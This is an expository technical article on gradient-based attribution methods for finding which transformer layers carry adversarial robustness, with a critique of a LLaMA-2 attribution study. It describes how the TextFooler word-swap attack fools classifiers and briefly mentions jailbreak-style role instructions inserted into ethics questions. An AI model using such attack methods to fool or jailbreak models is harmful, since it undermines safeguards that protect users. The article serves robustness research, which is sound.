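# Gradient-based attribution for locating the layers that carry adversarial robustness in transformer language models

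## What does it mean for a layer to carry adversarial robustness?

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next in a text. Its adversarial robustness is how well it keeps giving correct or safe outputs when someone has altered the input to make it fail. Almost all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of similar blocks. Robustness may depend on some parts of that stack much more than on others. One way to look for those parts is gradient-based attribution, which uses gradients, the derivatives also used in training, to estimate how much each part contributes to an output.

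Engineers want to know which layers carry adversarial robustness because removing the wrong parts when compressing a model could leave it working on ordinary text but failing under attack. Anyone trying to protect a model also has to choose which parts to protect, since protecting all of them is rarely practical.

Compression comes in several forms. Pruning removes weights, attention heads or whole blocks. Quantization stores weights or activations with fewer bits. Low-rank factorization replaces a weight matrix with the product of two smaller ones. A matrix with n rows and m columns holds nm numbers, while its two factors of rank r hold r(n + m) in total (Asante, Chowdhury and Li, 2025, *Decomposed Trust*). Cutting a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix to rank 512 therefore reduces it from about 16.8 million numbers to 4.2 million.

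### Inside a transformer

A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding table then maps each token to a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the rest of the computation as a series of additions to this vector. The running total for each token is its residual stream.

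Each block makes two additions. The attention half makes one and the feed-forward half, or MLP, makes the other:

h ← h + Attention(norm(h))

h ← h + MLP(norm(h))

Here h is the residual stream and norm is a rescaling step. The LLaMA models, a widely used open-weight family from Meta, use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root-mean-square size. The output of the next weights therefore depends on the vector's direction and hardly at all on its length. *LLaMA* (2023) rescales the input of each half of the block, whereas the original transformer rescaled the output.

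Only attention moves information from one token to another. Three weight matrices, q_proj, k_proj and v_proj, turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The model multiplies a token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, converts the results into weights that sum to one, and uses these weights to average the values. Several attention heads do this in parallel, and a fourth matrix, o_proj, maps their combined output back into the residual stream.

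The MLP works on each token separately and has three matrices. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write it as

MLP(x) = W_down · (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x))

where SiLU is a smooth curve that suppresses negative numbers and ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. The gate_proj and up_proj matrices expand the vector, typically to three or four times its width, and down_proj compresses the result back to the width of the residual stream. This design remains the most common one: *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among the models that use it. After the last block, the model rescales the residual stream once more and converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and from those scores into probabilities.

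Because blocks only add to the residual stream, whatever one block adds stays there until a later block cancels it. Sun and colleagues traced extreme values to one or two early blocks and found that they persist through most of the network. So a disturbance visible at block 20 may have entered at block 2.

In this literature, "layer" can mean a depth, such as everything in block 12, or a module type, such as the down_proj matrices of all blocks together. Mixing up the two meanings causes trouble. Asante and colleagues use both. Their formula scores the hidden representation at depth i, while their main ranking compares module types such as the embedding and down_proj. LLaMA-2 7B has 32 blocks and LLaMA-2 13B has 40, but Sun and colleagues give figures of 64 and 80 because they count the attention and MLP halves separately. Each block has seven matrices, so the 7B model has 224 and the 13B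 model has 280, besides the embedding table.

A result in one sense does not determine the result in the other. Suppose only the down_proj matrix in block 2 reacts strongly to an attack. An average over all 32 blocks could still rank down_proj first among module types, and an engineer who trusted that ranking would protect the other 31 down_proj matrices unnecessarily.

### Loss and gradient

The loss is a number that grows as the model does worse. For language models, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.7, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.3. Training adjusts the weights to bring the average loss down.

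A gradient is the rate at which the loss changes when a value in the model changes slightly. If the gradient at one number in the residual stream is −0.2, then raising that number by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.002. A single backward pass through the network computes the gradient for every weight and every activation (the intermediate numbers the model computes for a given input), so gradient methods take much less compute than changing each part separately and rerunning the model. However, a gradient only describes the effect of small changes, and turning it into a score for a whole layer takes a further step.

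### Attacking a sentence

A trained sentiment classifier labeled this film review negative: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." When "contrived situations" was replaced with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", the classifier switched its label to positive, though a person would still read the review as negative.

The example comes from TextFooler, an attack that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*. It needs only the classifier's answers and confidence scores. It ranks words by how far the classifier's confidence in the right label falls when each one is deleted. It then starts with the most important word, skipping stop words such as "the", and gathers up to 50 near-synonyms. It discards those that have a different part of speech or that change the sentence's meaning too much, according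 to an automatic measure of similarity. If a remaining candidate changes the classifier's answer, the attack succeeds. Otherwise, it keeps the substitute that lowers that confidence most and moves to the next word.

On short film reviews, this cut the accuracy of BERT, an earlier transformer from Google, from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing about one word in six. Most of that drop came from the choice of which words to change. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT's accuracy was still 68.3%. Larger models can be vulnerable too. *DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad safety evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, includes an example in which GPT-4 changed its judgement of a sentence's sentiment when "experienced" was swapped for "skilled".

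### GLUE and its attacked counterpart

To measure robustness, researchers need clean and attacked versions of the same questions. The clean questions usually come from GLUE, a set of nine English language-understanding tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from existing datasets. Three of the tasks matter most for layer attribution. In SST-2, the model classifies a sentence from a film review as positive or negative. In QQP, it decides whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. In MNLI, it decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither.

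In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) ran 14 kinds of attack on GLUE questions, with BERT and RoBERTa as targets, and then asked people to check the results. Around 90% of the attacked texts were invalid because their meaning had changed or they misled human readers too. The texts that passed the filtering make up the AdvGLUE benchmark.

DecodingTrust introduced AdvGLUE++, a successor to AdvGLUE with newer target models. It took examples from GLUE's development sets, using all of SST-2 and a sample of 1,000 from each of the large tasks, such as QQP and MNLI. It then ran five word-level attacks on three chat models: Alpaca-7B, Vicuna-13B and StableVicuna-13B. TextBugger introduces typos, while TextFooler and the other three attacks replace words, using different methods to find substitutes. Because these models answer in words, the attacks targeted the probability that the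 model gave to each candidate label after the prompt.

The attacks in AdvGLUE++ were made against particular models, such as Alpaca and Vicuna, and this affects everything built on the dataset. Both models are derived from the first LLaMA models, so testing LLaMA-2 on AdvGLUE++ measures its resistance to attacks aimed at related models. This can be a much milder test than attacking LLaMA-2 directly. When Jin and colleagues gave BERT film reviews that had fooled an older kind of network, it classified 87.9% correctly, but attacks aimed at BERT itself on the same dataset reduced its accuracy to 13.6%. Attacks made against one model can still lower another's accuracy, however. GPT-4 averaged 78.2% on AdvGLUE but only 55.6% on the AdvGLUE++ texts made against Alpaca.

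The other is label quality. If a word swap changes the true answer, a model that correctly changes its prediction is counted as fooled. In an example from Jin and colleagues, the premise is about a kid who is running. Changing the hypothesis from "a kid is running" to "a girl is running" means it no longer follows from the premise, so a classifier should change its answer. Given the 90% figure from Wang and colleagues, automatically attacked text probably contains some cases like this.

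The usual summary of a test like this is the accuracy drop, which is accuracy on the clean inputs minus accuracy on their attacked versions. If a model correctly classifies 184 of 200 film reviews in clean form (92%) and 138 after the attack (69%), its accuracy drop is 23 percentage points. This is a net figure, since the attack could have produced the 138 by turning 50 right answers wrong and 4 wrong answers right.

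A small drop in accuracy under attack indicates robustness only if the clean accuracy was high. A model that answers "positive" to every review in a balanced set scores 50% both before and after the attack, but it isn't robust in any useful sense. This matters especially for compressed models, because compression can push a model towards guessing.

Misclassifying altered text is also a different failure from giving in to a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a safety-trained model comply with a request it should refuse. A word-swap attack disguises the input without changing the task, and it succeeds if the model gives the wrong label. In a jailbreak, the attacker often states the harmful request openly but surrounds it with instructions or a story, and the model answers when it should refuse. Some cases combine features of both. Asante and colleagues put instructions such as "You are an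 immoral assistant" into questions about right and wrong, and counted how often the model then labelled immoral acts "not wrong". But the parts of a network that help it read a reworded film review may not help it refuse, so locating the layers that resist jailbreaks requires separate evidence.

### Three things that "carry" can mean

Someone who says that a layer carries robustness could be making any of three claims:

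- The attack changes this layer more than it changes other layers.
- This layer passes on the damage, so that giving it back its clean activity would repair the answer.
- Removing or compressing this layer makes the model easier to attack.

These sound like three ways of putting one fact. A toy model shows that they are not. Let a classifier have three modules, A, B and C, that each add a number to a final score. A score above zero means "negative review", which is the right answer. Here are the contributions for one review and two attacked versions of it:

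| Module | Clean | Mild attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | +3 | −1 | −3 |
| C | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Total | +5 | +1 | −1 |

Module A's activity shifts by 10 units under either attack, but in a direction that doesn't affect the final score, so its contribution is zero in every column. Module B responds to the words that the attacker swaps, and Module C responds to a phrase that the attacker leaves unchanged, such as "estranged from reality". The mild attack fails and the strong one succeeds.

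The attack changes A the most, by 10 units, compared with at most 6 for B and none for C. When clean activity is restored in one module at a time during the strong attack, restoring A or C leaves the total at −1, while restoring B raises it to +5 and corrects the answer, so B passes on the damage. Removing A changes nothing. Removing B brings the total to +2 in every column, and both attacks fail. Removing C still leaves the clean review correct, at +3, but both attacks now succeed. A compressor should therefore leave C alone, even though the attack does not change it.

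Real networks are messier because modules take their inputs from each other, but experiments show the same gaps. The standard way to test whether a component passes on damage is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another and measures the effect on the output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching in different directions answers different questions. Copying clean activations into an attacked run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying attacked activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. If the right answer requires two components together, restoring either one alone does nothing, but corrupting either one breaks the answer. If either component is enough, restoring one brings back the right answer, but corrupting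 only one does nothing.

Removal has a weakness too, because other components can compensate for the one removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) disabled the attention half of one block and found that the attention half of another block made up for part of the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation at about 70% of the missing contribution. A component can therefore do important work in the intact model and look fairly unimportant when removed. This matters less for compression, because a compressed model can benefit from the same compensation.

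Measurements of change can still be useful. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) measured how much a system prompt (the instructions that precede a user's message) alters the representations at each depth in 17 models. They accept that such a change does not show that the layer causes the behaviour, so they added a patching test, in which they overwrote the five most-changed blocks with activations from a run without the prompt, then did the same for the five least-changed. Patching the most-changed blocks had the larger effect on the output in 16 of the 17 models. This is encouraging, but the test was not demanding. It used ten coding questions per model and required a margin of only 0.01 on a rough measure of how much of the output looked like code. The study also tested system prompts rather than attacks.

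Locating something in a model looks easier than using its location to change the model. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested whether edits to the weights that rewrite single facts work best at the layers where patching locates those facts. The patching results explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation in editing success, after accounting for which layer was edited. Compressing a matrix differs from editing a fact, but both change weights, so the result is a reason to test a layer ranking by compressing the layers and attacking the model again before relying on it.

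## How is a gradient turned into a score for a layer?

When LLaMA-2 7B processes a 20-token film review, its residual stream has 4,096 values per token after each of its 32 blocks, or about 2.6 million activations in total. A backward pass gives a gradient for each one. To rank the blocks, a researcher has to decide what to multiply each gradient by and how to combine the results into one number per block, and two reasonable choices can rank the same blocks in opposite orders.

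### The gradient, and gradient times activation

The simplest score is the gradient itself. Let F be the output to explain, such as the score a classifier gives to "negative", and let h be one activation. The gradient ∂F/∂h measures how sensitive F is to a small change in h. It doesn't account for the size of h, so it is a poor guide to how much the model relies on h for a particular input. In a linear model, an activation of 0.01 with a gradient of 5 contributes 0.05 to the output, while an activation of 10 with a gradient of 1 contributes 10.

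Multiplying the gradient by the activation fixes this, and a first-order Taylor expansion shows what the product means. For a small change d,

F(h + d) ≈ F(h) + (∂F/∂h) · d

Setting the activation to zero is a change of d = −h. Substituting this and rearranging gives

F(h) − F(0) ≈ (∂F/∂h) · h

Gradient times activation estimates how much F would fall if h became zero and the later parts of the network ran as usual. For a vector of activations, the estimate is the sum of the products for its entries. If F is a loss, a positive product means removing the activation would reduce the loss, so the activation was making the model worse on this input.

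Setting an activation to zero is often a large change, though, and the estimate can then be badly wrong. Take F(h) = 1 − exp(−h), which rises steeply and then levels off, much as a classifier's confidence does once it has enough evidence. At h = 2, removing the activation lowers F by 0.86. But the slope there is only 0.135, so gradient times activation estimates a drop of 0.27.

| h | Gradient | Gradient times activation | True effect of setting h to zero |
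|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

If these were four components, the score would rank h = 4 last, although removing it does the most damage. This problem is usually called saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an extreme example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. The gradient is zero everywhere on the flat part, so the product is zero too.

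The estimate can also be too high, as Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan point out in *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018). If the next unit outputs max(h − 1, 0) and h is 1.1, the output is 0.1 but the gradient is 1. Gradient times activation is then 1.1, eleven times the true effect.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with saturation by measuring the slope along the whole route from a starting point to the actual input, instead of only at the end. Their method, integrated gradients, gives input i the score

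IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here x is the input and x′ is a baseline, an input that is supposed to carry no information. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to x. In the example above, with a baseline of zero and h = 2, the score is 2 · ∫₀¹ exp(−2α) dα = 1 − exp(−2), or about 0.86, which is exactly the effect of true removal.

The match follows from a property called completeness, which means that the scores of all inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′), the change in output between the baseline and the input. If there is only one input, its score is the whole change.

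A computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at m points along the line. With a baseline of zero and a single point at the input, the formula becomes gradient times activation, which gives 0.27 here. Five evenly spaced points give 0.70, 20 give 0.82 and 50 give 0.85. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking that the scores add up to the change in output, and using more points if they don't.

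Completeness fixes the total attribution but not how it is divided among the inputs. Suppose F is the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs go from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole change of 1 to the first input, because the first input is the smaller one along the straight line between these points. Another method, from economics, switches the inputs on one at a time in every possible order and averages the results, which assigns half the change to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

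They defend their method with axioms because they found no experiment that could distinguish a flaw in the attribution method from a badly behaved model or the effect of unnatural test inputs. Among methods that integrate gradients along a single path, only the straight line always treats interchangeable inputs alike. But this argument assumes that attributions should come from integrating along a single path. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the mathematics, makes the same point about later proofs of this kind.

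The axioms also leave the choice of baseline to the user. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an all-zero embedding. No real word has this embedding, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words vectors with small norms, so zero is a natural limit. That argument is about embeddings, and it is much less clear that a zero vector in a middle layer of a transformer represents an absence of information.

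### Taking the integral inside the network

Integrated gradients scores inputs, such as words. Dhamdhere and colleagues extended it to hidden units with a measure they called conductance. For a hidden unit y, it is

Cond(y) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) · (∂y/∂x_i) dα

The gradients are again those along the line from x′ to x. The formula follows from the chain rule and keeps only the part of each input's effect that passes through y. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that this equals an ordinary path integral computed on the hidden layer. In practice, one moves the input from the baseline to its real value in m steps, multiplies the gradient at y by the change in y at each step, and adds up the products.

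Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with simpler scores on an image classifier. For each of 100 images, they switched off the ten highest-scoring filters one at a time. The correlation between a filter's score and the resulting fall in the classifier's output was 0.79 for conductance and 0.92 for gradient times activation. They discounted the higher figure because switching off one filter at a time is similar to taking a gradient. Conductance did better when they used the scores to pick filters for training new classifiers. With five filters, average accuracy was 69% for conductance and 57% for gradient times activation. The first test is arguably more relevant to compression, which also removes parts of a network, though many at once.

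Because conductance satisfies completeness, summing it over units cannot rank blocks by depth. The conductances of all units in any one hidden layer add up to F(x) − F(x′), so in a transformer the full residual stream after block 3 gets the same total as the full residual stream after block 30. Conductance can still divide a block's total among its units. It can also compare attention and MLP modules, whose totals can vary because part of the signal bypasses each module along the residual stream.

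One alternative is to give each block its own baseline, as Mersha and Kalita (2026) do in *Explainable AI* with Context-Aware Layer-wise Integrated Gradients. At each block, they move the hidden state in a straight line from the baseline to its real value, average the gradients over 50 steps, and sum over the hidden dimensions to get a signed score for every token. They then multiply these scores by the gradients of the attention weights, average over heads, and multiply the resulting matrices across all blocks. Although the method computes token scores at every block, its main output is a ranking of words by their influence on the prediction.

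The intermediate scores give a profile over depth. For the sentence "This movie was absolutely amazing", Mersha and Kalita found that relevance in a 12-block BERT stayed low through block 4, rose to a peak at block 8 and reached its highest value at block 12. This profile covers only one sentence, and it is hard to interpret as a ranking of blocks. With a separate baseline at block 8, the total measures the effect of replacing the entire hidden state there with the baseline. The first eight blocks all contribute to that state, so a high total doesn't single out block 8.

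*IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) applies the model's final rescaling and output matrix directly to the residual stream after each block. This gives the probability the model would assign to the next token if it stopped there. A block's score is the change in this probability since the previous measured block, so the scores sum exactly to the total change.

The score leaves out any effect that a block has by feeding later blocks, and Nguyen states that no method can both count a layer's total effect and make the scores add up in this way. This omission is serious for robustness, because an early block that corrects the representation of a reworded sentence may affect the output only through later blocks. The scores also depend on which blocks are measured. When a small Llama model wrote "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi", block 12 was credited with 0.96 of the probability of "capital", but it was the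 first block measured, so its score included the contribution of everything before it. Nguyen proposes checking the scores by removing blocks but reports no such test.

The choice of baseline also matters inside a block. Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026), in *LIG*, split each BERT block into its attention and MLP parts and measured how much each token's vector contributes to the others. They checked whether the product of the two parts' measurements agreed with a measurement of the whole block. The attention baseline had by far the most influence on the agreement, and the MLP baseline had little. The best attention baseline replaced every token's vector with that of the token being explained. This makes a token's contribution to itself zero by construction, so they had to estimate that contribution separately.

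### Layer saliency for text classifiers

Grad-CAM, a method from image recognition, also uses gradient times activation. Hou and Castanon (2023), in *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers*, adapted it to text classifiers. They take the classifier's score for a class, before it becomes a probability, and compute gradient times activation at the output of block l. They then add up the products over all K features at each position and replace negative totals with zero:

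s_l = ReLU( Σ_k (∂y/∂h_l^k) · h_l^k )

This gives one number for each position in the text. But after several rounds of attention, the vector at position 5 contains information from the whole sentence, so its score may not belong to the fifth word. To trace the scores back to words, Hou and Castanon pass each position's vector through the model's language-model head, which converts it into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. They keep only the tokens that occur in the input and divide each position's score among them according to these probabilities.

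They then judged each layer by how meaningful its word scores were. In one test, they revealed a hidden sentence one piece at a time, starting with the words scored as most important, and recorded how quickly the classifier became accurate. In another, they hid the important words and recorded how quickly accuracy fell. In a third, they counted how many top words appeared for more than one class, since a word that strongly signals a positive review shouldn't also signal a negative one.

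On SST-2, blocks 5 to 8 of the 12-block model RoBERTa-base gave the best results. Hou and Castanon averaged accuracy over the whole process of revealing the words. The average was 0.867 when scores from block 7 set the order, 0.797 with scores from the embeddings, and 0.748 with a random order. On a set of news articles, the best blocks were 6, 8 and 9.

The tests show only that gradients taken at block 7 pick out the right words. Because those gradients reflect everything that happens after block 7, the results don't show that the block itself matters most for sentiment. A block could score well on these tests even if it could safely be removed.

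### Scoring weights instead of activations

Compression changes weights, so it makes sense to score them directly. The same Taylor expansion works, with a weight θ in place of the activation. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, used a score of this kind to prune a network once, before training it. The derivation imagines a switch c_j on each weight, with 1 for keeping it and 0 for removing it. The gradient of the loss L with respect to the switch, when every switch is at 1, gives the score:

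s_j = |∂L/∂c_j| = |θ_j · ∂L/∂θ_j|

*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) explains that this approximates how much the loss would change if the switch were set to 0. Taylor pruning covers methods that rank weights, or groups of weights, by such a Taylor expansion.

Scores for weights and activations are closely related. If a matrix W turns an input x into an output y = Wx, then adding up the signed products over all its weights gives

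Σ_ij W_ij · ∂L/∂W_ij = Σ_tokens (∂L/∂y) · y

The right-hand side is gradient times activation for the matrix's output. The two sides are equal because setting every weight to zero has the same effect on the rest of the network as setting the output to zero. This equality doesn't generally hold for the SNIP score, which takes the absolute value of each weight's product with its gradient before summing. If two weights have products of +0.4 and −0.4, removing both has an estimated effect of zero, but their SNIP scores add up to 0.8. A sum of absolute values also tends to be larger for larger matrices, which favors the MLP matrices over most attention matrices.

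Most compression methods don't set whole matrices to zero. For quantization and low-rank factorization, the first-order estimate multiplies each gradient by the actual change in the weight, θ_compressed − θ. A matrix could be easy to approximate, and therefore a good one to compress, even if removing it would badly damage the model.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates the result of activation patching without copying any activations between runs. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the true effect and its estimate as

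true effect = F(a + δ) − F(a)

estimate = (∂F/∂a) · δ

Here a is the activation in one run, and δ is the other run's activation minus a. To estimate the effect of restoring a component's clean activation in an attacked run, we take the gradient in the attacked run and set δ = a_clean − a_attacked. If we replace the activation with zero instead, δ = −a, and the same formula gives gradient times activation with the sign flipped.

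This makes a large difference to what the score measures, as the toy classifier with modules A, B and C shows. The strong attack changed B's contribution from +3 to −3 and left C's at +2. Because the contributions simply add up, every gradient of the total with respect to a contribution is 1 and the estimates are exact:

| Module | Effect on the total of removing it during the attack | Effect on the total of restoring its clean value |
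|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | +3 | +6 |
| C | −2 | 0 |

Attribution patching gives C a score of zero because the attack didn't change it. Only the estimate of the effect of removing C shows that the classifier needs it.

Asante and colleagues use a third quantity. They compute the size of gradient times activation on clean text and again on attacked text, and take the difference:

a_i = ‖(∂ℓ/∂h_i) h_i‖₂

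Δ_i = |a_i^clean − a_i^adv|

Here ℓ is the loss, h_i is the representation at layer i, and the double bars stand for the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares. Δ_i is their attribution sensitivity. It estimates neither the effect of removing the layer nor the effect of restoring it, and it can miss the damage entirely. In the toy classifier, with the total in place of the loss, B's product goes from +3 to −3 under the strong attack. Its size is 3 both times, so its attribution sensitivity is zero. Under the mild attack, which fails, B goes from +3 to −1 and its sensitivity is 2. (With a real loss, the gradient also changes between the two runs, which adds a distortion of its own.)

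Attribution patching subtracts activations position by position, so the clean and attacked texts need to line up. A typo often splits a word into more tokens and shifts everything after it. Attribution sensitivity avoids this problem because it compares two sizes instead.

Attribution patching also inherits the weakness of any first-order estimate. Zhang and Wang show that its error is

½ δᵀHδ + a smaller remainder

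where H is the matrix of second derivatives of F, which describes how the slope itself changes. They suggest computing this term to flag and correct doubtful scores. In the earlier example, replacing h = 2 with zero has a true effect of 0.86. The first-order estimate is 0.27 and the correction adds another 0.27, which still leaves it well short. Their warning sign is the size of the correction relative to the estimate. Here the ratio is 1, which they treat as a sign that the estimate is unreliable. Splitting the change into five smaller steps and correcting each one gives 0.84.

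### From thousands of numbers to one

Each of these methods gives a number for every activation or weight, and a layer ranking needs a single number for each layer. Suppose that two layers have just four products each:

| | Layer P: +6, −5, 0, 0 | Layer Q: +3, +3, +3, +3 | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 1 | 12 | Q |
| Sum of absolute values | 11 | 12 | Q |
| L2 norm | 7.8 | 6 | P |
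| Largest absolute value | 6 | 3 | P |

Only the signed sum is the Taylor estimate of the effect of setting the whole layer to zero. In the sum of absolute values, effects cannot cancel each other, and the L2 norm gives extra weight to a few large values. The formula from Asante and colleagues is ambiguous. If the product inside the bars is a dot product, it is a single number, and the norm only removes its sign. If it is a vector of separate products, their Taylor argument does not support the score as an estimate of the effect of removal. Under that second reading, P would rank first in this example, even though removing Q has twelve times the estimated effect.

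A norm also grows with the number of entries. If the output of up_proj is three times as wide as the output of down_proj and their typical entries are the same size, the norm for up_proj is about 1.7 times as large. Dividing each norm by the square root of the width removes this effect.

Averaging over tokens can hide a large score at a single token. When an attack swaps one word in a 20-token review, one layer may score 10 at that word and 0 everywhere else, while another scores 1 at every token. The mean is 0.5 for the first layer and 1 for the second, but the L2 norm over tokens is 10 for the first and about 4.5 for the second, so the ranking reverses. A study of word-swap attacks would do well to report the scores at the changed words separately.

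Pooling over depth works the same way. If down_proj scores 16 in block 2 and 0.1 in each of the other 31 blocks, its mean is 0.6. A q_proj that scores 0.4 in every block has a lower mean but a higher median, so the ranking depends on whether one uses the mean or the median.

The order of the steps also matters. Suppose a layer's score rises by 2 under attack on one review and falls by 2 on another. The average absolute change is 2, but the difference between the average scores is 0. A study of attribution sensitivity therefore needs to state whether it averages the absolute changes for each pair of texts or compares the average scores, and to report how much the layer rankings change under other reasonable choices.

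### What each score costs

The compute requirements below are for one input, or for one pair of clean and attacked texts if the method compares the two. m is the number of steps along the path, and L is the number of blocks.

| Score | What it estimates | Forward and backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Effect of a tiny change | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Gradient times activation, or times weight | Effect of setting it to zero | 1 forward, 1 backward |
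| Layer saliency | Which words matter, as seen from one block | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Attribution sensitivity | Change in the size of gradient times activation | 2 forward, 2 backward |
| Attribution patching | Effect of swapping in the other run's activation | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| Second-order correction | The same effect, more accurately | A further 1 forward and 2 backward per component |
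| Integrated gradients on the input | Each word's share of the change from the baseline | m forward, m backward |
| Conductance | Share of that change passing through a unit | m forward, m backward |
| Integrated gradients at every block | Effect of replacing each block's state with its baseline | L × m forward, L × m backward |
| Activation patching | Nothing: it measures the effect directly | 1 forward per component, plus 1 to record activations |

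With m steps, conductance needs only m passes for the whole network because every layer uses the same steps from baseline to input. If each block has its own baseline, it also needs its own path, so with 50 steps a 12-block BERT needs 600 forward and backward passes per sentence, and LLaMA-2 7B would need 1,600. According to Zhang and Wang, integrated gradients for patching takes about 25 GPU-days per task in models with 8 billion parameters or more.

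Whether researchers need gradients depends on what they want to rank. Patching every attention head or neuron in a large model takes a great deal of computing. But LLaMA-2 7B has only 224 matrices in its blocks, so testing each one directly takes 224 forward passes per review, or 44,800 for a set of 200 short reviews, which is a modest amount. To rank whole matrices or blocks, researchers can therefore measure the effect of each one and use gradients only as a first guess.

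## Which layers did the attribution study of LLaMA-2 single out?

Many low-rank factorization methods compress some layers more than others, usually based on accuracy on clean text. Asante and colleagues computed attribution sensitivity for eight versions of LLaMA-2 to find which layers matter for resisting attacks. The token embedding had the highest average sensitivity in all eight versions, and down_proj always ranked in the top four of eight module types.

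The study's two main results concern the embedding and down_proj. Its tables support the embedding result fairly well, but they support only a weaker version of the down_proj result. A third finding, that the important modules depend on model size, comes mostly from one task.

### Eight models and three tasks

Meta released LLaMA-2 in Base versions, which only predict the next token, and Chat versions, which it trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Asante and colleagues used both versions with 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They made four more models by fine-tuning each Base model separately on mathematics and on programming. They also fine-tuned the Chat models and measured their accuracy under attack, but did not compute attribution scores for them.

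The clean texts came from the GLUE tasks SST-2, QQP and MNLI, and the attacked texts from AdvGLUE++. As before, a module's sensitivity is the absolute difference between the size of its gradient times activation on clean text and on attacked text. Eight models, three tasks and eight module types (the seven matrices in each block, plus the embedding) give 192 sensitivities.

Each sensitivity covers a module type at all depths, so the study doesn't show which blocks matter. Asante and colleagues don't state how they combined the blocks, which makes it hard to compare down_proj with the embedding, since a model has only one embedding table. On QQP, Base 7B has a sensitivity of 0.0354 for down_proj and 0.0200 for the embedding. If 0.0354 is an average over blocks, the average down_proj matrix is more sensitive than the embedding. If it is a sum, the average matrix has a sensitivity of only 0.0011,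 and the embedding is 18 times as sensitive. They also don't state how many texts they used.

### The published ranking

These are the sensitivities of the Base and Chat models, averaged over the three tasks:

| Module type | Chat 7B | Base 7B | Chat 13B | Base 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.2733 | 0.1893 | 0.0138 | 0.0231 |
| gate_proj | 0.0609 | 0.0372 | 0.0043 | 0.0067 |
| up_proj | 0.0335 | 0.0282 | 0.0041 | 0.0066 |
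| down_proj | 0.0276 | 0.0294 | 0.0085 | 0.0137 |
| v_proj | 0.0250 | 0.0232 | 0.0036 | 0.0054 |
| k_proj | 0.0225 | 0.0198 | 0.0063 | 0.0107 |
| q_proj | 0.0172 | 0.0111 | 0.0050 | 0.0070 |
| o_proj | 0.0116 | 0.0067 | 0.0035 | 0.0043 |

The embedding is the most sensitive layer at 7B, four to five times as sensitive as gate_proj. At 13B, it is only about 1.6 times as sensitive as down_proj in the Chat model and 1.7 times in the Base model.

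Asante and colleagues explain the embedding's position by noting that it is the first place where an attack can take effect. That is also a reason to be careful, because swapping a word replaces one of the vectors that the embedding table supplies, which changes the embedding's output whether or not the attack succeeds. They suggest that down_proj is sensitive to disturbances because it is a bottleneck, compressing the wide vector inside the MLP before passing it on. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

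At 7B, the three MLP matrices rank second, third and fourth in both models, while at 13B those ranks go to down_proj, k_proj and q_proj. Asante and colleagues take this as a sign that a model's size can influence which modules are responsible for its robustness.

Finally, the study argues that the layers that matter depend on the task. It associates SST-2 with the embedding and k_proj because sentiment depends heavily on individual words. It associates QQP and MNLI with the MLP because these tasks require the model to compare two sentences.

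### One task dominates the 7B averages

The results for Base 7B look quite different when the tasks are separate:

| Module type | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI | Average of all three | Average without MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.0247 | 0.0200 | 0.5232 | 0.1893 | 0.0224 |
| gate_proj | 0.0094 | 0.0126 | 0.0897 | 0.0372 | 0.0110 |
| down_proj | 0.0073 | 0.0354 | 0.0455 | 0.0294 | 0.0214 |
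| up_proj | 0.0088 | 0.0121 | 0.0638 | 0.0282 | 0.0105 |
| v_proj | 0.0083 | 0.0138 | 0.0475 | 0.0232 | 0.0111 |
| k_proj | 0.0141 | 0.0191 | 0.0261 | 0.0198 | 0.0166 |
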